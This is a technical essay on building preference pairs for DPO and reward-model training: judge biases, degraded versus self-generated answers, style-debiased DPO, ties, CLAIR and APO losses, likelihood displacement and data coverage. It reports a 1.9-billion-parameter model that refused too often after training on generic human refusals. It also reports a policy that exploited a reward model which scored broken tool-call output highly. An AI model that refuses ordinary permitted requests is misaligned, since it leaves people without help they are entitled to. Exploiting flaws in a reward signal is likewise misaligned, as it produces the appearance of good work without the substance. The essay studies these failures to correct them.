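Length is the easiest of these biases to measure, and it affects people as well as models. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected stories from a Reddit forum and used readers' votes to decide which of two stories was better. Before they corrected for length, the longer story won in 65.25% of pairs. A reward model trained on such pairs strongly preferred longer stories.

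Judges and reward models also respond to style. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on reWordBench, which alters benchmark questions and answers in ways meant to preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. An ordinary reward model based on Gemma-2-9B picked the better answer 80.6% of the time on the standard benchmark and 60.0% on the altered one. Training on pairs labeled by such a model passes some of this sensitivity on to the policy.

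Position bias, a judge's tendency to favor the first or second answer it reads, works differently because an answer's position doesn't change its text. If the developer shuffles the answers, position bias only adds label noise. It becomes a preference for one model's style if that model's answers always come first. Fein and colleagues showed their judges each pair in both orders and averaged the results, which doubles the number of judgments.

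Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own writing, is harder to separate from quality. A strong judge's answers may really be better, so a higher win rate for them does not prove bias. Comparing the judge's labels with those of people, or of a judge from another model family, gives a better indication. The risk is greatest when the judge's model also wrote some of the answers, because its preferences then favor one generator throughout the dataset.

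Even good judges may not recognise quality reliably enough to outweigh these biases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training, agreed with the votes on 73% of LitBench's length-balanced test pairs, and the small model Llama 3.1 8B agreed on 58%. Newer models may do better, but the votes are an imperfect measure of quality.

### Human refusals that the policy would not write

A systematic difference between human and model text can do harm even when the developer wants the policy to learn the behavior in the chosen answer. The refusals in *Index SLM Technical Report* are the clearest example.

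The Chinese video company Bilibili built a 1.9-billion-parameter model that refused too often and lost earlier abilities when trained toward human-written refusals it was unlikely to produce. Training toward refusals the model wrote itself did not cause these problems. The human refusals came from a curated collection, and the developers obtained the model's own by telling it in the system prompt to refuse.

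A likely reason is that improbable tokens produce larger updates. When training raises the log-probability of a token that has probability $p$, the gradient on that token's score is proportional to $1-p$, which is 0.1 for a token at 90% and 0.99 for one at 1%. A refusal full of improbable tokens therefore changes the model more, including parameters that other answers depend on.

The report's example suggests another explanation for the extra refusals. The question is how to create a computer virus. The human-written answer is "I am sorry, but I cannot answer this question for now", followed by an invitation to ask another question. The self-generated answer specifically declines to give steps for making computer viruses. The human-written refusal would fit any request, so a model trained on it may refuse more often across all requests. If so, human-written refusals that addressed the particular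 request might have worked better, and human authorship was only part of the problem.

The report gives no separate figures for the two kinds of refusal, so the size of the effect is unknown. The final model was trained on more than 100,000 pairs covering writing, instructions and safety. Its overall score on an internal three-point scale rose slightly, from 2.295 to 2.318. The developers treat its knowledge score as essentially unchanged, though it fell from 2.218 to 2.123.

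Developers who create rejected answers by degrading human texts should check the chosen answers' probability under the policy before training. If it is very low, they can first fine-tune on the chosen answers, or start from the policy's own answers instead, as CLAIR does.

### Correct answers on the rejected side

In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) studied the reverse problem, in which the policy's own answers are always the rejected ones. They wanted a model to answer questions about documents from its training. They first trained it on text generated from the documents, then used DPO with a reference ("gold") answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected. If the model's answer is wrong, this should discourage the mistake.

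The rejected answers usually weren't wrong. The researchers had GPT-5-mini score how well each one agreed with the facts, from 0 to 1, and counted answers that scored below 0.5 as wrong. In QuALITY, a dataset of questions about long stories, only about a third of the 52,582 rejected answers were wrong. In AToKE, a dataset of facts that change over time, 14.8% of 387,287 were wrong. The rest differed from the gold answers only in style.

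One question is about how a character named Charlie reacts to the Chrysler Building in a ruined city. The gold and rejected answers both pick option C, with 76 and 116 words of reasoning respectively. Ordinary DPO lowers the probability of the rejected answer, including the correct fact it contains.

These pairs are noisy in the sense of the last section, because the rejected answer is about as good as the chosen one. But their effects do not cancel as random errors would. Every gold answer follows one template and every rejected answer comes from the same model, so the style differs in the same way in every pair.

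Yamamoto and Kawahara's correction uses the style-only pairs to oppose the others. They reverse the labels of the style-only pairs, so that training favors the model's own style there. If a fraction $p$ of the $N$ pairs contain a real factual error, the style-only pairs receive the weight

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The total push toward the gold style is then $Np - wN(1-p) = 0$. With two factual pairs and three style-only pairs, for example, $w$ is 2/3, so the two factual pairs' pushes toward the gold style balance the three style-only pairs' pushes of 2/3 away from it. The push from the factual errors remains. Discarding the style-only pairs would leave a push toward the gold style, because the factual pairs also differ in style.

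The researchers also added a penalty whenever a correct rejected answer became less probable than it was at the start. They left the token that ends an answer out of the calculation because, when it was included, reversing most of the pairs taught the model not to stop, and it repeated the same sentence until it reached the length limit.

In the test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the QuALITY stories without being shown the stories. The table gives each method's best result during training.

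| Training after the documents | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.2% |
| DPO, learning rate from the original DPO paper | 52.8% |
| DPO, a quarter of that rate | 56.5% |
| SamPO, a version of DPO that corrects for length | 57.3% |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.2% |

The best result for style-debiased DPO came from a single run. Three runs averaged 58.55%, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, so its lead over SamPO is uncertain. Style-debiased DPO had also fallen to 58.0% by the end of training, when SamPO reached its best result.

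The difference was much larger on AToKE, where a model might have to say which team the footballer Brian Kidd played for in 1970, or which team he joined later. A version of Llama trained only on the generated text answered 88.5% of the questions correctly. Ordinary DPO reduced this to 73.8%, while style-debiased DPO raised it to 98.2%. The results come from one run, and GPT-5-mini both sorted the training pairs and marked the answers.

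Results for other models support the diagnosis, since ordinary DPO did more harm when more of the answers it pushed down were correct. It lowered accuracy by 35.9 points for Qwen3-8B, where 13.2% of the rejected answers were wrong, but by 1.1 points for Gemma4-E2B, where 73.4% were wrong.

The correction assumes that the difference in style is the same in every pair. It guarantees balance only at the start of training, before the pairs' weights diverge. It also removes only the average difference in style, not any correlation between style and accuracy. These are strong assumptions for creative writing, where style is often part of what makes one answer better.

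### Passing both answers through the same model

A simple way to hide authorship in degraded data is to have a model write both answers. An editor model paraphrases the human text without changing its quality, and the paraphrase becomes the chosen answer. A degraded version of the paraphrase becomes the rejected one. Both then contain model-written phrasing, but the rejected answer has gone through one more edit. Paraphrasing the original and the degraded text separately would equalise the number of edits, but the editor model might repair the flaw while paraphrasing.

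Srivastava and colleagues warn that paraphrasing an answer may also accidentally alter its content. Their experiment labelled each original and its paraphrase as a tie, meaning equally good, so it doesn't show how well degraded paraphrases would work as rejected answers.

The extra model call for each text costs little. The bigger drawback is that the policy no longer learns from the human wording, which is often the reason for using human texts. This may not matter for factual answers, and the paraphrase should also be more probable under the policy, but for fiction, paraphrasing could remove what the developer paid for.

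A developer can use the same paraphrases as a test without training on them. If a reward model trained on the degraded pairs consistently scores human originals above faithful paraphrases, it has probably learned to score text partly by who wrote it.

### Using human text on both sides

LitBench removes the contrast between human and machine writing more completely, since people wrote both stories in each pair. Its training set has 43,827 pairs made from 50,309 stories, so one author's habits are unlikely to predict the winner across the whole dataset.

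Votes introduce other biases, and Fein and colleagues had to filter heavily to reduce them. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs whose votes differed by less than 25%. Older stories have had more time to collect votes, so they kept a pair only if the winning story was also the newer one. They then sorted the pairs by difference in length and removed some until longer and shorter winners were balanced.

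Fein and colleagues trained the same 1-billion-parameter reward model on several versions of the data and found that filtering made it more accurate. Accuracy levelled off at about 65% without the rule about posting time, and at 70% with that rule but no length balancing. The fully filtered set did better than both, even though a less filtered version had 1.03 million pairs, more than 20 times as many. The best of the larger reward models reached 78%.

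They tested whether this carried over to machine-written stories by generating 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and having a reward model pick the best and worst. People preferred the story picked as best 57% of the time and the one picked as worst 41% of the time. So what the reward model had learned about quality applied to machine-written stories, but only weakly.

Human pairs of this kind exist only where many people answer the same prompt and others rate the results. They also lack the control that degradation offers. Two independently written stories differ in plot, characters and almost everything else, and the votes don't show which difference mattered. Both stories may be improbable under the policy, so the problem with human refusals could recur.

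### Adding pairs that differ only in irrelevant ways

Another remedy leaves the original pairs alone and adds ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ in some irrelevant feature. The developer marks either answer as chosen at random. If $m$ is the scaled margin between the two answers, the average loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The loss on a tie is lowest, at 0.693, when $m$ is zero, and rises to 1.127 when $m$ is 2 or −2. Ties therefore penalise any weight on the irrelevant feature. In the first example, where quality and length always moved together, adding ties that differ only in length removes the weight on length, because quality alone can separate the other pairs equally well. In real data, where quality and style are harder to separate, ties usually shrink the unwanted weight without removing it.

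Srivastava and colleagues' method, Crome, combines ties with degradation. A language model lists the qualities that matter for an answer, such as accuracy, then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one quality at a time. To make ties, the researchers paired two existing answers with an unrelated question. Two answers about zinc are equally useless to someone who asks how to repot a fern, so any preference between them must come from something irrelevant to the question, which the developer doesn't need to identify.

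Crome trains reward models on *UltraFeedback* plus these new pairs, keeping only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model got wrong or was unsure about. For Gemma-2-9B, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 81.2% to 87.8% when the reward model read both answers together, and from 79.1% to 85.5% when it scored each separately. An earlier method that also adds neutral pairs reached 82.5% and 83.5%, respectively. Most of Crome's advantage over it came from safety and reasoning. On the harder chat questions, Crome did worse than the earlier method when scoring answers separately, with 65.8% compared to 69.2%.

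Every version with ties outperformed one that used only the improved and worsened answers. This is evidence that targeted edits leave shortcuts even when each edit is meant to change a single quality. The evidence comes from reward models, but the same kind of tie would work with DPO because both answers in a tie share a prompt.

Attaching an unrelated question to a human text and its degraded copy is attractive because it needs no new writing. The two texts still differ in authorship, so training the model to treat them as tied discourages it from using authorship to choose between answers. But the method assumes that the flaw stops mattering when the question changes. Clumsy prose and an inconsistent point of view are faults whatever the question, and a tie would teach the model to ignore them. The method therefore suits principles about relevance better than principles about style.

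Adding ties also increases the compute needed for training. Moya and colleagues limit this by choosing only the most useful ties. A tie has no effect when its margin $m$ is zero, and its effect grows with the size of $m$. They therefore train on the original pairs first, measure the margin on each candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction. In their experiments, which included language models, these ties reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as a larger number of randomly selected ties.

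### Controlling length

Length is easier to control than most other features because a program can count it. With degradation, the developer can tell the editor model to keep the length the same, then discard the rewrites that change it. This rules out principles such as "keep the answer short". With model comparison, the developer can balance the pairs by length, as LitBench does, but this means discarding data.

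The loss can also correct for length. SamPO, the method in Yamamoto and Kawahara's comparison, randomly samples the same number of tokens from each answer and computes the margin from those. It improved on ordinary DPO without discarding any pairs, but the model's answers shrank to two words, the label "Answer" and a letter. Style-debiased DPO produced answers of about 200 words that included the supporting facts. Correcting for length can therefore remove one shortcut while the policy still learns another, such as preferring the gold answers' fixed closing line.

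## What happens when the two answers are almost identical

Training can pick up fewer shortcuts when two answers differ in fewer ways, so people who degrade text carefully aim for a minimal pair. But very close pairs can lead DPO to lower the probability of the chosen answer along with that of the rejected one, even as its loss falls.

### Improving the policy's own answer

The main experiment on minimal pairs improved answers instead of degrading them. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had the policy answer a prompt, then had a stronger model improve the answer with as few changes as possible. They used the policy's answer as the rejected one and the revision as the chosen one, and called this method CLAIR.

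In one example, the prompt includes a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answer gives the number in Paris as two in one place and three in another, and GPT-4-turbo's revision corrects the mistake. The revision also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, so even this pair differs in more than accuracy.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets from the same 32,000 *UltraFeedback* prompts, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy. The first used CLAIR. For the second, GPT-4-turbo picked the better of two answers from the policy. The third reused *UltraFeedback* answers from other models, with their existing labels. The fourth paired the policy's answer with one that GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch, which was always the chosen one. GPT-4-turbo supplies the chosen answer in both the first and fourth datasets, so comparing these two gives some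 idea of what the closeness of the two answers contributes.

CLAIR's pairs were the closest by both token overlap and edit distance. The two answers in a pair shared 43.1% of their tokens, and turning one into the other took 1,108 single-character edits. Pairs of answers from the policy were nearly as close, at 39.1% and 1,258 edits. Since 1,108 characters is roughly a 180-word paragraph, CLAIR's pairs are much less alike than the two zinc answers.

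### Anchored objectives

A preference label ranks two answers without showing whether either is good. Suppose the chosen answers in a dataset deserve 8 out of 10, the rejected ones deserve 6, and the policy's own answers already deserve 9. Raising the probability of the chosen answers would make the policy worse. This is a risk with *UltraFeedback*, where models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen answers.

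D'Oosterlinck and colleagues therefore proposed anchored preference optimisation (APO), a family of losses that control each answer's probability separately. With $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ for $\beta$ times the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, two members of the family are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(\hat r_w) + \sigma(\hat r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(\hat r_w) - \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$$

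APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both probabilities, the rejected answer's more, and is meant for models whose own answers are already better than the chosen ones.

The policy was trained for 18 epochs on each dataset and tested after every epoch on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. It scored 41.45% before training. The table gives the best change from that score after any epoch, in percentage points.

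| Dataset | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down | Imitating the chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | +0.55 | +7.65 | −1.05 | +0.65 |
| Two answers from the policy | +4.00 | +4.65 | +3.65 | +0.65 |
| Two answers from other models | +1.10 | +0.80 | +2.70 | −1.95 |
| GPT-4-turbo's new answer and the policy's | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 | +2.45 |

CLAIR with APO-zero gave the largest gain, closing 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. With ordinary DPO, CLAIR gained almost nothing, and pairs of answers from the policy did much better. CLAIR's advantage also depends on the test. On a later version of MixEval-Hard, it gained 5.95 points with APO-zero and pairs from the policy gained 5.35. On AlpacaEval 2, the pairs from the policy did better. Picking the best of 18 epochs on the test itself inflates every figure.

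The last row is stronger evidence that closeness helps. When GPT-4-turbo wrote its answers from scratch instead of revising the policy's, training made the policy worse with every preference loss. The probabilities of the answers changed similarly during training on both datasets, so the results probably differ because of what the policy learned from each. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the difference to the many irrelevant ways in which two independently written answers vary.

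### Editing up and degrading down

People can also create these pairs by improving drafts. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used 1,282 paragraphs drafted by language models and then improved by trained writers, who made about eight edits to each. They trained reward models on 1,000 of these pairs and on the writers' quality scores for both versions. Their best model agreed with 74.3% of the judgements in a benchmark of 4,729 writing comparisons, while GPT-4o, given no examples, agreed with 40.9%. Part of this lead comes from recognising human authorship, but the model also agreed with 67.3% of the judgements when people had written both texts.

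Chakrabarty and colleagues then undid the edits in held-out paragraphs and put them back one at a time. The reward model's median score rose by 0.2 with each edit, although it was trained only on unedited and fully edited paragraphs. A model trained on pairs eight edits apart can apparently still detect a single edit, so the training pairs may not need to be as similar as possible.

Judges would struggle to label pairs that are only one edit apart. Nine professional writers ranked texts in sets of three, each set containing a model's draft and two machine-made revisions. When the reward model's scores for two texts differed by 0.5 or less, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time, compared with 80% when the scores differed by more than 3. Deliberately improving or damaging a text provides a label even when a judge's choice would be close to chance, but the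 label is correct only if the edit has the intended effect.

Revising an answer upward requires an editor that writes better than the policy. A cheaper model may be enough to degrade one, since it only has to do specific damage. With CLAIR, the policy wrote the rejected answer, so that answer starts out more probable than the revision. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that the rejected answers were still more probable after training, even though training had made the revisions more probable relative to them. With a degraded human text, both answers may be improbable from the start. Neither study compares the two directions on the same prompts.

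### Which tokens cancel

To see why DPO struggles with close pairs, it helps to split the margin into tokens. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* sets out, an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, each of which depends on the text before it:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Before the first difference, the two answers have the same tokens in the same context, so the terms for those tokens are equal and cancel exactly in both the margin and its gradient.

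A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. At the first token where the two answers differ, the gradient has the effect the developer wants. It pushes the chosen token's logit up and the rejected token's logit down by equal amounts, and doesn't push the other logits at that position.

The trouble starts after the difference. The two answers may continue with the same words, but these words now follow different text and have different probabilities, so their terms cancel only in part. Cui and colleagues use an argument about this that Pal and colleagues published in 2024. Suppose that a shared token has probability $s_w$ in the chosen answer and $s_l$ in the rejected one. If the model's internal state is nearly the same in both, the net push on the token's logit is proportional to

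$$(1 - s_w) - (1 - s_l) = s_l - s_w$$

When both answers contain the same token after the point where they differ, that token is often easier to predict in the chosen answer, because the text before it has no mistake. If its probability is 0.9 in the chosen answer and 0.8 in the rejected one, the chosen answer pushes its logit up by 0.1 and the rejected answer pushes it down by 0.2. Together they make the token less probable, even though it belongs to the chosen answer. A long shared ending can repeat this small push hundreds of times, while the signal about the mistake comes from a few tokens.

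How much cancels therefore depends on where the edit falls. The good zinc rewrite begins with "In trials" and the original with "Zinc", so nothing cancels exactly, even though both answers end with the same advice on taste and timing. If the caveat had come in the last sentence, everything before it would have cancelled and there would have been no shared ending.

### When both probabilities fall

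In likelihood displacement, the chosen answer becomes less probable while the margin grows. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the chosen answer from −50 to −55 and that of the rejected answer from −51 to −66. The log-ratios are −5 and −15, so the margin is 10. With $\beta = 0.1$ the scaled margin is 1, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313. A developer who watches only the loss would conclude that training is going well, but the chosen answer is now about 150 times less probable than at the start.

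The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so the lost probability must go to answers outside the pair, and the DPO loss doesn't control which ones. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes a harmful case where training a model to refuse unsafe requests moved probability from the refusals to answers with the opposite meaning. This tended to happen when the chosen and rejected answers were similar. The remedy was to compute a CHES score for each pair, which measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers are, and remove the pairs with the highest scores.

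*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises research on a "squeezing effect", in which DPO shifts probability from most answers to the one the model was already most likely to give. If that answer is good, the policy may improve even though both answers in the pair have become less probable.

Some fall is also unavoidable, however different the two answers are. The same work summarises an argument that applies when the reference model already writes answers like the chosen ones. The average log-ratio of such answers is then

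$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big] \le 0$$

Any change to the policy lowers this average. Developers commonly fine-tune the model on the chosen answers first, and those who do should therefore expect the probability of those answers to drop a little during DPO.

### The failure on tool calls

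Training on nearly identical pairs failed most clearly with Cui and colleagues' tool calls. In the hexagon example, the two answers differ only in the extra setting "n: 4". When the researchers trained on such pairs with DPO, the probabilities of both the correct and the faulty calls fell, and the gradient became very small.

They argue that the gradient vanishes because the two calls are almost equally probable. This explanation is incomplete, because two tokens can be equally probable and still have opposite gradients, as they do where the calls first differ. The gradient would also shrink if the policy had quickly learned to tell the two calls apart. In either case, the fall in the probability of correct calls is likelihood displacement.

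A reward model trained on the same kind of pairs was highly accurate on both training and evaluation data, but gave a high score to an output with formatting errors and stray pieces of code. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning on this reward model's scores got 1.2 out of 100 for tool names and parameters on the Tool-Alpaca benchmark, while the same model trained with KTO got 52.3. A reward model that has seen only correct and nearly correct calls probably has little basis for scoring a badly broken one.

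### Displacement with less similar answers

Likelihood displacement also occurs when the two answers are clearly different. For *Rethinking DPO*, Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 1% of *UltraFeedback*, whose answers come from different models and are far from identical. Under DPO, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell, and the rejected answers' fell faster. The training ran for 100 epochs, and so much repetition exaggerates the effect.

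Cho and colleagues blame the logarithm in the loss. If the chosen answer starts with probability 0.4, raising that to 1 adds only 0.92 to the margin. Lowering a rejected answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.001 adds 4.6, with no limit as it falls further. This makes it easy to reduce the loss through the rejected answer alone. The argument is weaker for long answers, because raising the probability of a chosen answer with a log-probability of −50 can add up to 50 to the margin.

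### Changing the loss

Several remedies make a fall in the chosen answer's probability costly. The most direct is to add the imitation loss on the chosen answer, $-\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, to the DPO loss. Pal and colleagues' method, DPO-Positive, instead subtracts a penalty from the scaled margin whenever the chosen answer falls below its starting probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l - \lambda \max(0, -\hat r_w)\big)$$

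Cho and colleagues' Bounded-DPO limits how much the policy can gain by suppressing the rejected answer. In the margin, it replaces the policy's probability for that answer with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \pi_{\text{mix}} = \lambda \pi_\theta + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}$$

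The mixture cannot fall below $(1-\lambda)$ times the reference probability. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair and a loss that falls at every step, the chosen answer keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its starting probability, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ it loses at most half.

The example of falling probabilities shows how differently these losses respond to the same change:

| Loss | Before training | After both probabilities fall |
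|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.313 |
| DPO plus imitation, $\alpha = 1$ | 50.693 | 55.313 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.693 | 1.701 |
| Bounded-DPO, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.693 | 0.932 |
| APO-zero | 0 | −0.195 |
| APO-down | 0 | −0.354 |

APO-down is designed to lower both probabilities, so its loss falls. More surprisingly, APO-zero's loss also falls. APO-zero does not prevent displacement, and its first training step points in the same direction as DPO's. The methods differ after that because DPO always gives the two answers equal weight, while APO-zero weights each answer separately by $\sigma(\hat r)(1-\sigma(\hat r))$, which is largest when the answer is at its starting probability. After the fall in the example, the weights are 0.235 for the chosen answer and 0.149 for the rejected one, so the push to raise the chosen answer is now stronger than the push to lower the rejected one.

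KTO, which Cui and colleagues used for their tool calls, works in a similar way but compares each log-ratio with the policy's overall drift from the reference model instead of with zero. They argue that KTO raises the correct tokens after a difference because the chosen answer has the larger weight. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, that weight would have to be more than twice the rejected answer's, which makes their explanation less convincing than their good results with KTO.

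The imitation term is effective but hard to tune. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, it initially pushes the chosen answer up 20 times as strongly as DPO does, so the training is mostly imitation. In the run of 100 epochs, it drove the probability of the chosen answers towards 1 and moved the policy far from the reference model.

Cho and colleagues also compared the losses on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. After training on *UltraFeedback*, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.7 with DPO, 72.5 with DPO-Positive, 73.5 with the imitation term and 74.3 with Bounded-DPO. A half-billion-parameter model scored 25.3, 26.5, 26.0 and 27.2, in the same order. The differences are small, each score comes from one run, and the training pairs weren't minimal, so the results don't show which loss would work best on degraded texts.

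Later work suggests that keeping the chosen answer's probability high shouldn't be the only goal. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected a fully trained policy's answers to new prompts. They then checked whether each half of the DPO gradient, at earlier points in training, moved the policy towards those answers. On prompts like those in the training data, most of the movement came from the half that pushes the policy towards the chosen answers. On prompts from a different dataset, this was true only early in training, and the half that pushes the policy away from the rejected answers contributed more later.

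A variant of DPO gradually shifts weight from the chosen answers to the rejected ones. By the end of training, little or nothing pushes up the probability of the chosen answers, yet the resulting policies do better on AlpacaEval than those trained with ordinary DPO. That probability can evidently fall moderately while the policy's answers improve.

### Scoring pairs by distance and reward

Most pairs from model comparison have the opposite problem, since two independently written answers differ in hundreds of tokens. Huang and Goyal proposed a score for such pairs, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), which estimates how much of the difference between two answers is useful:

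$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers, $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits between them, and $p_\Delta$ is the gap between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair scores highly if the chosen answer is clearly better and the two answers are otherwise close.

They trained three small models on differently built datasets with the same 60,000 *UltraFeedback* prompts. These are the averages for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had a length-corrected AlpacaEval score of 12.6 before training:

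| Pairs | Token edits | Log-probability gap | Reward gap | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of five answers from the policy | 427 | 32 | 0.028 | 22.4 |
| One answer each from Gemma and Mistral, ranked by a reward model | 542 | 226 | 0.020 | 14.1 |
| The same answers, with Gemma's always chosen | 542 | 226 | 0.010 | 13.3 |

The closest pairs worked best, but they also had the largest reward gap and came from the policy itself. A result for Llama-3.2-1B helps separate these factors. Training on the best and worst of five Gemma answers raised its score from 14.2 to 24.6, while training on its own answers raised it to 22.8. The Gemma pairs were closer, 370 edits apart instead of 434, but had a smaller reward gap. So pairs from a single model can work well even if that model isn't the policy.

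Across all the datasets, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in AlpacaEval score. The correlation was 0.43 for the reward gap alone, and −0.51 and −0.55 for the two distances. DCRM therefore predicts the improvement slightly better than any of its parts, but it accounts for only about a third of the variation.

Huang and Goyal also used the score to choose pairs from existing answers, instead of pairing the best with the worst. For Llama-2's own answers, this reduced the average distance within each pair from 427 to 370 edits and the reward gap only from 0.028 to 0.025. The new pairs gave better results with all three sources of answers tested.

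### Choosing how close to make the pairs

DCRM would be a poor guide to degraded texts, because it gives high scores to the kind of nearly identical pairs on which DPO failed. A pair with a reward gap of 0.004, one edit and a log-probability gap of 2 would score about 11 times as high as a typical pair with a reward gap of 0.04, 400 edits and a log-probability gap of 50. Huang and Goyal's datasets did not cover this extreme, since even their closest pairs averaged more than 300 edits.

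Making the two answers more alike therefore seems to help when they differ by hundreds of tokens, most of them irrelevant, and to do harm when it leaves only a few tokens different. Degrading one sentence falls between these cases, where there is little direct evidence. The risk of harm should be greater for long texts. The first sentence makes up about a third of the zinc answer, but one altered sentence in a 2,000-word story is around 1% of the text and may be followed by a very long passage that both versions share.

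One possible remedy, untested in these experiments, is to move the text before the edit into the prompt and end both answers soon after the edit. Moving the earlier text loses nothing because those tokens cancel anyway, and stopping early removes most of the shared ending. This doesn't suit flaws that only become apparent later, such as a clue that the story never explains.

The developer can also repeat the flaw throughout the text, so that more tokens contribute to the training signal. The flaw need not be severe, since Pan and colleagues argue that once two answers differ enough, making the rejected one even worse has limited benefit. With either approach, the developer should record the chosen answers' log-probability during training and read samples from the policy if it falls steeply, because the problem won't be visible from the loss alone.

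## Which mistakes the rejected answers cover

A preference pair directly discourages only the mistakes in its rejected answer, however close the two answers are. The range of mistakes covered depends on the developer's list of written principles when the rejected answers are degraded texts, and on what the policy gets wrong when they are sampled from the policy.

### Named mistakes and actual mistakes

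Suppose a model that answers health questions buries the answer under background information 30% of the time, cites a trial that doesn't exist 5% of the time, and gives a wrong dose 1% of the time. The developer has written principles about buried answers and wrong doses but hasn't noticed the invented trials.

| Mistake | In 1,000 answers sampled from the policy | In 1,000 degraded answers |
|---|---|---|
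| Buries the answer | about 300 | 500 |
| Gives a wrong dose | about 10 | 500 |
| Cites an invented trial | about 50 | 0 |

The developer would need to sample about 50,000 model answers to collect 500 wrong doses. Degrading human-written text can produce as many wrong doses as the developer wants, but it produces only the kinds of mistakes that the principles mention.

A sampled mistake also has to end up in a useful pair. If the developer pairs the 1,000 answers at random, about 10 of the 500 pairs will have a wrong dose in exactly one answer. The judge then has to notice the wrong dose and not prefer that answer for some other reason.

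An editor model told to insert a particular mistake may not insert it in the form the policy makes. If the policy confuses milligrams with micrograms, an editor model that doubles every dose produces a different kind of wrong dose. Including the same number of rejected answers for each mistake isn't necessarily best either, because some mistakes matter more than others. Removing wrong doses from 1% of answers is well worth the effort, but removing clumsy opening sentences from 1% may not be.

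### Why a fixed dataset can leave gaps

The theory of coverage starts from a weakness of the DPO loss, which depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in a pair. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the third of which is an invented trial, and the data compare only the first two. If the first should be three times as probable as the second, a policy that gives the three answers probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.075, 0.025 and 0.9.

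In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved a stricter version, which assumes that training recovers the true rewards of the two covered answers almost exactly, and not only the difference between them. Some probability can still move to the third answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, underestimating both rewards by 0.01 moves about 9.5% of the probability to it. If the reference model gave that answer a probability of zero, the divergence from the reference model becomes infinite.

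To rule this out, the data must include every answer that a policy might come to favor. Song and colleagues call this global coverage. If $\mu$ is the distribution that the answers in the dataset come from, it requires a constant $C$ such that, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \le C$$

If an answer makes up 0.01% of the data but 10% of some policy's output, $C$ is at least 1,000. For data sampled from the reference model, DPO's shortfall from the best policy is provably at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error in the rewards it learns. $C$ is finite in practice because a language model gives every text some probability, but it can be so large that the guarantee is worthless.

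Reinforcement learning needs less coverage, because it calculates its divergence penalty on the policy's own answers, so the penalty applies as soon as the policy starts to produce the third answer. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, the trained policy's divergence from the reference model is at most $2R/\beta$. The data have to cover only policies within that distance, which Song and colleagues call local coverage. The constant this requires is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller.

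They turned this into a method called HyPO, which trains with DPO on the fixed pairs and adds a divergence penalty calculated on the policy's own unlabelled answers. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with HyPO to summarise Reddit posts won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 44.4% with DPO. Its divergence from the reference model was 49, against 69 with DPO. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on *UltraFeedback*, the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score was 30.7 with HyPO and 28.4 with DPO.

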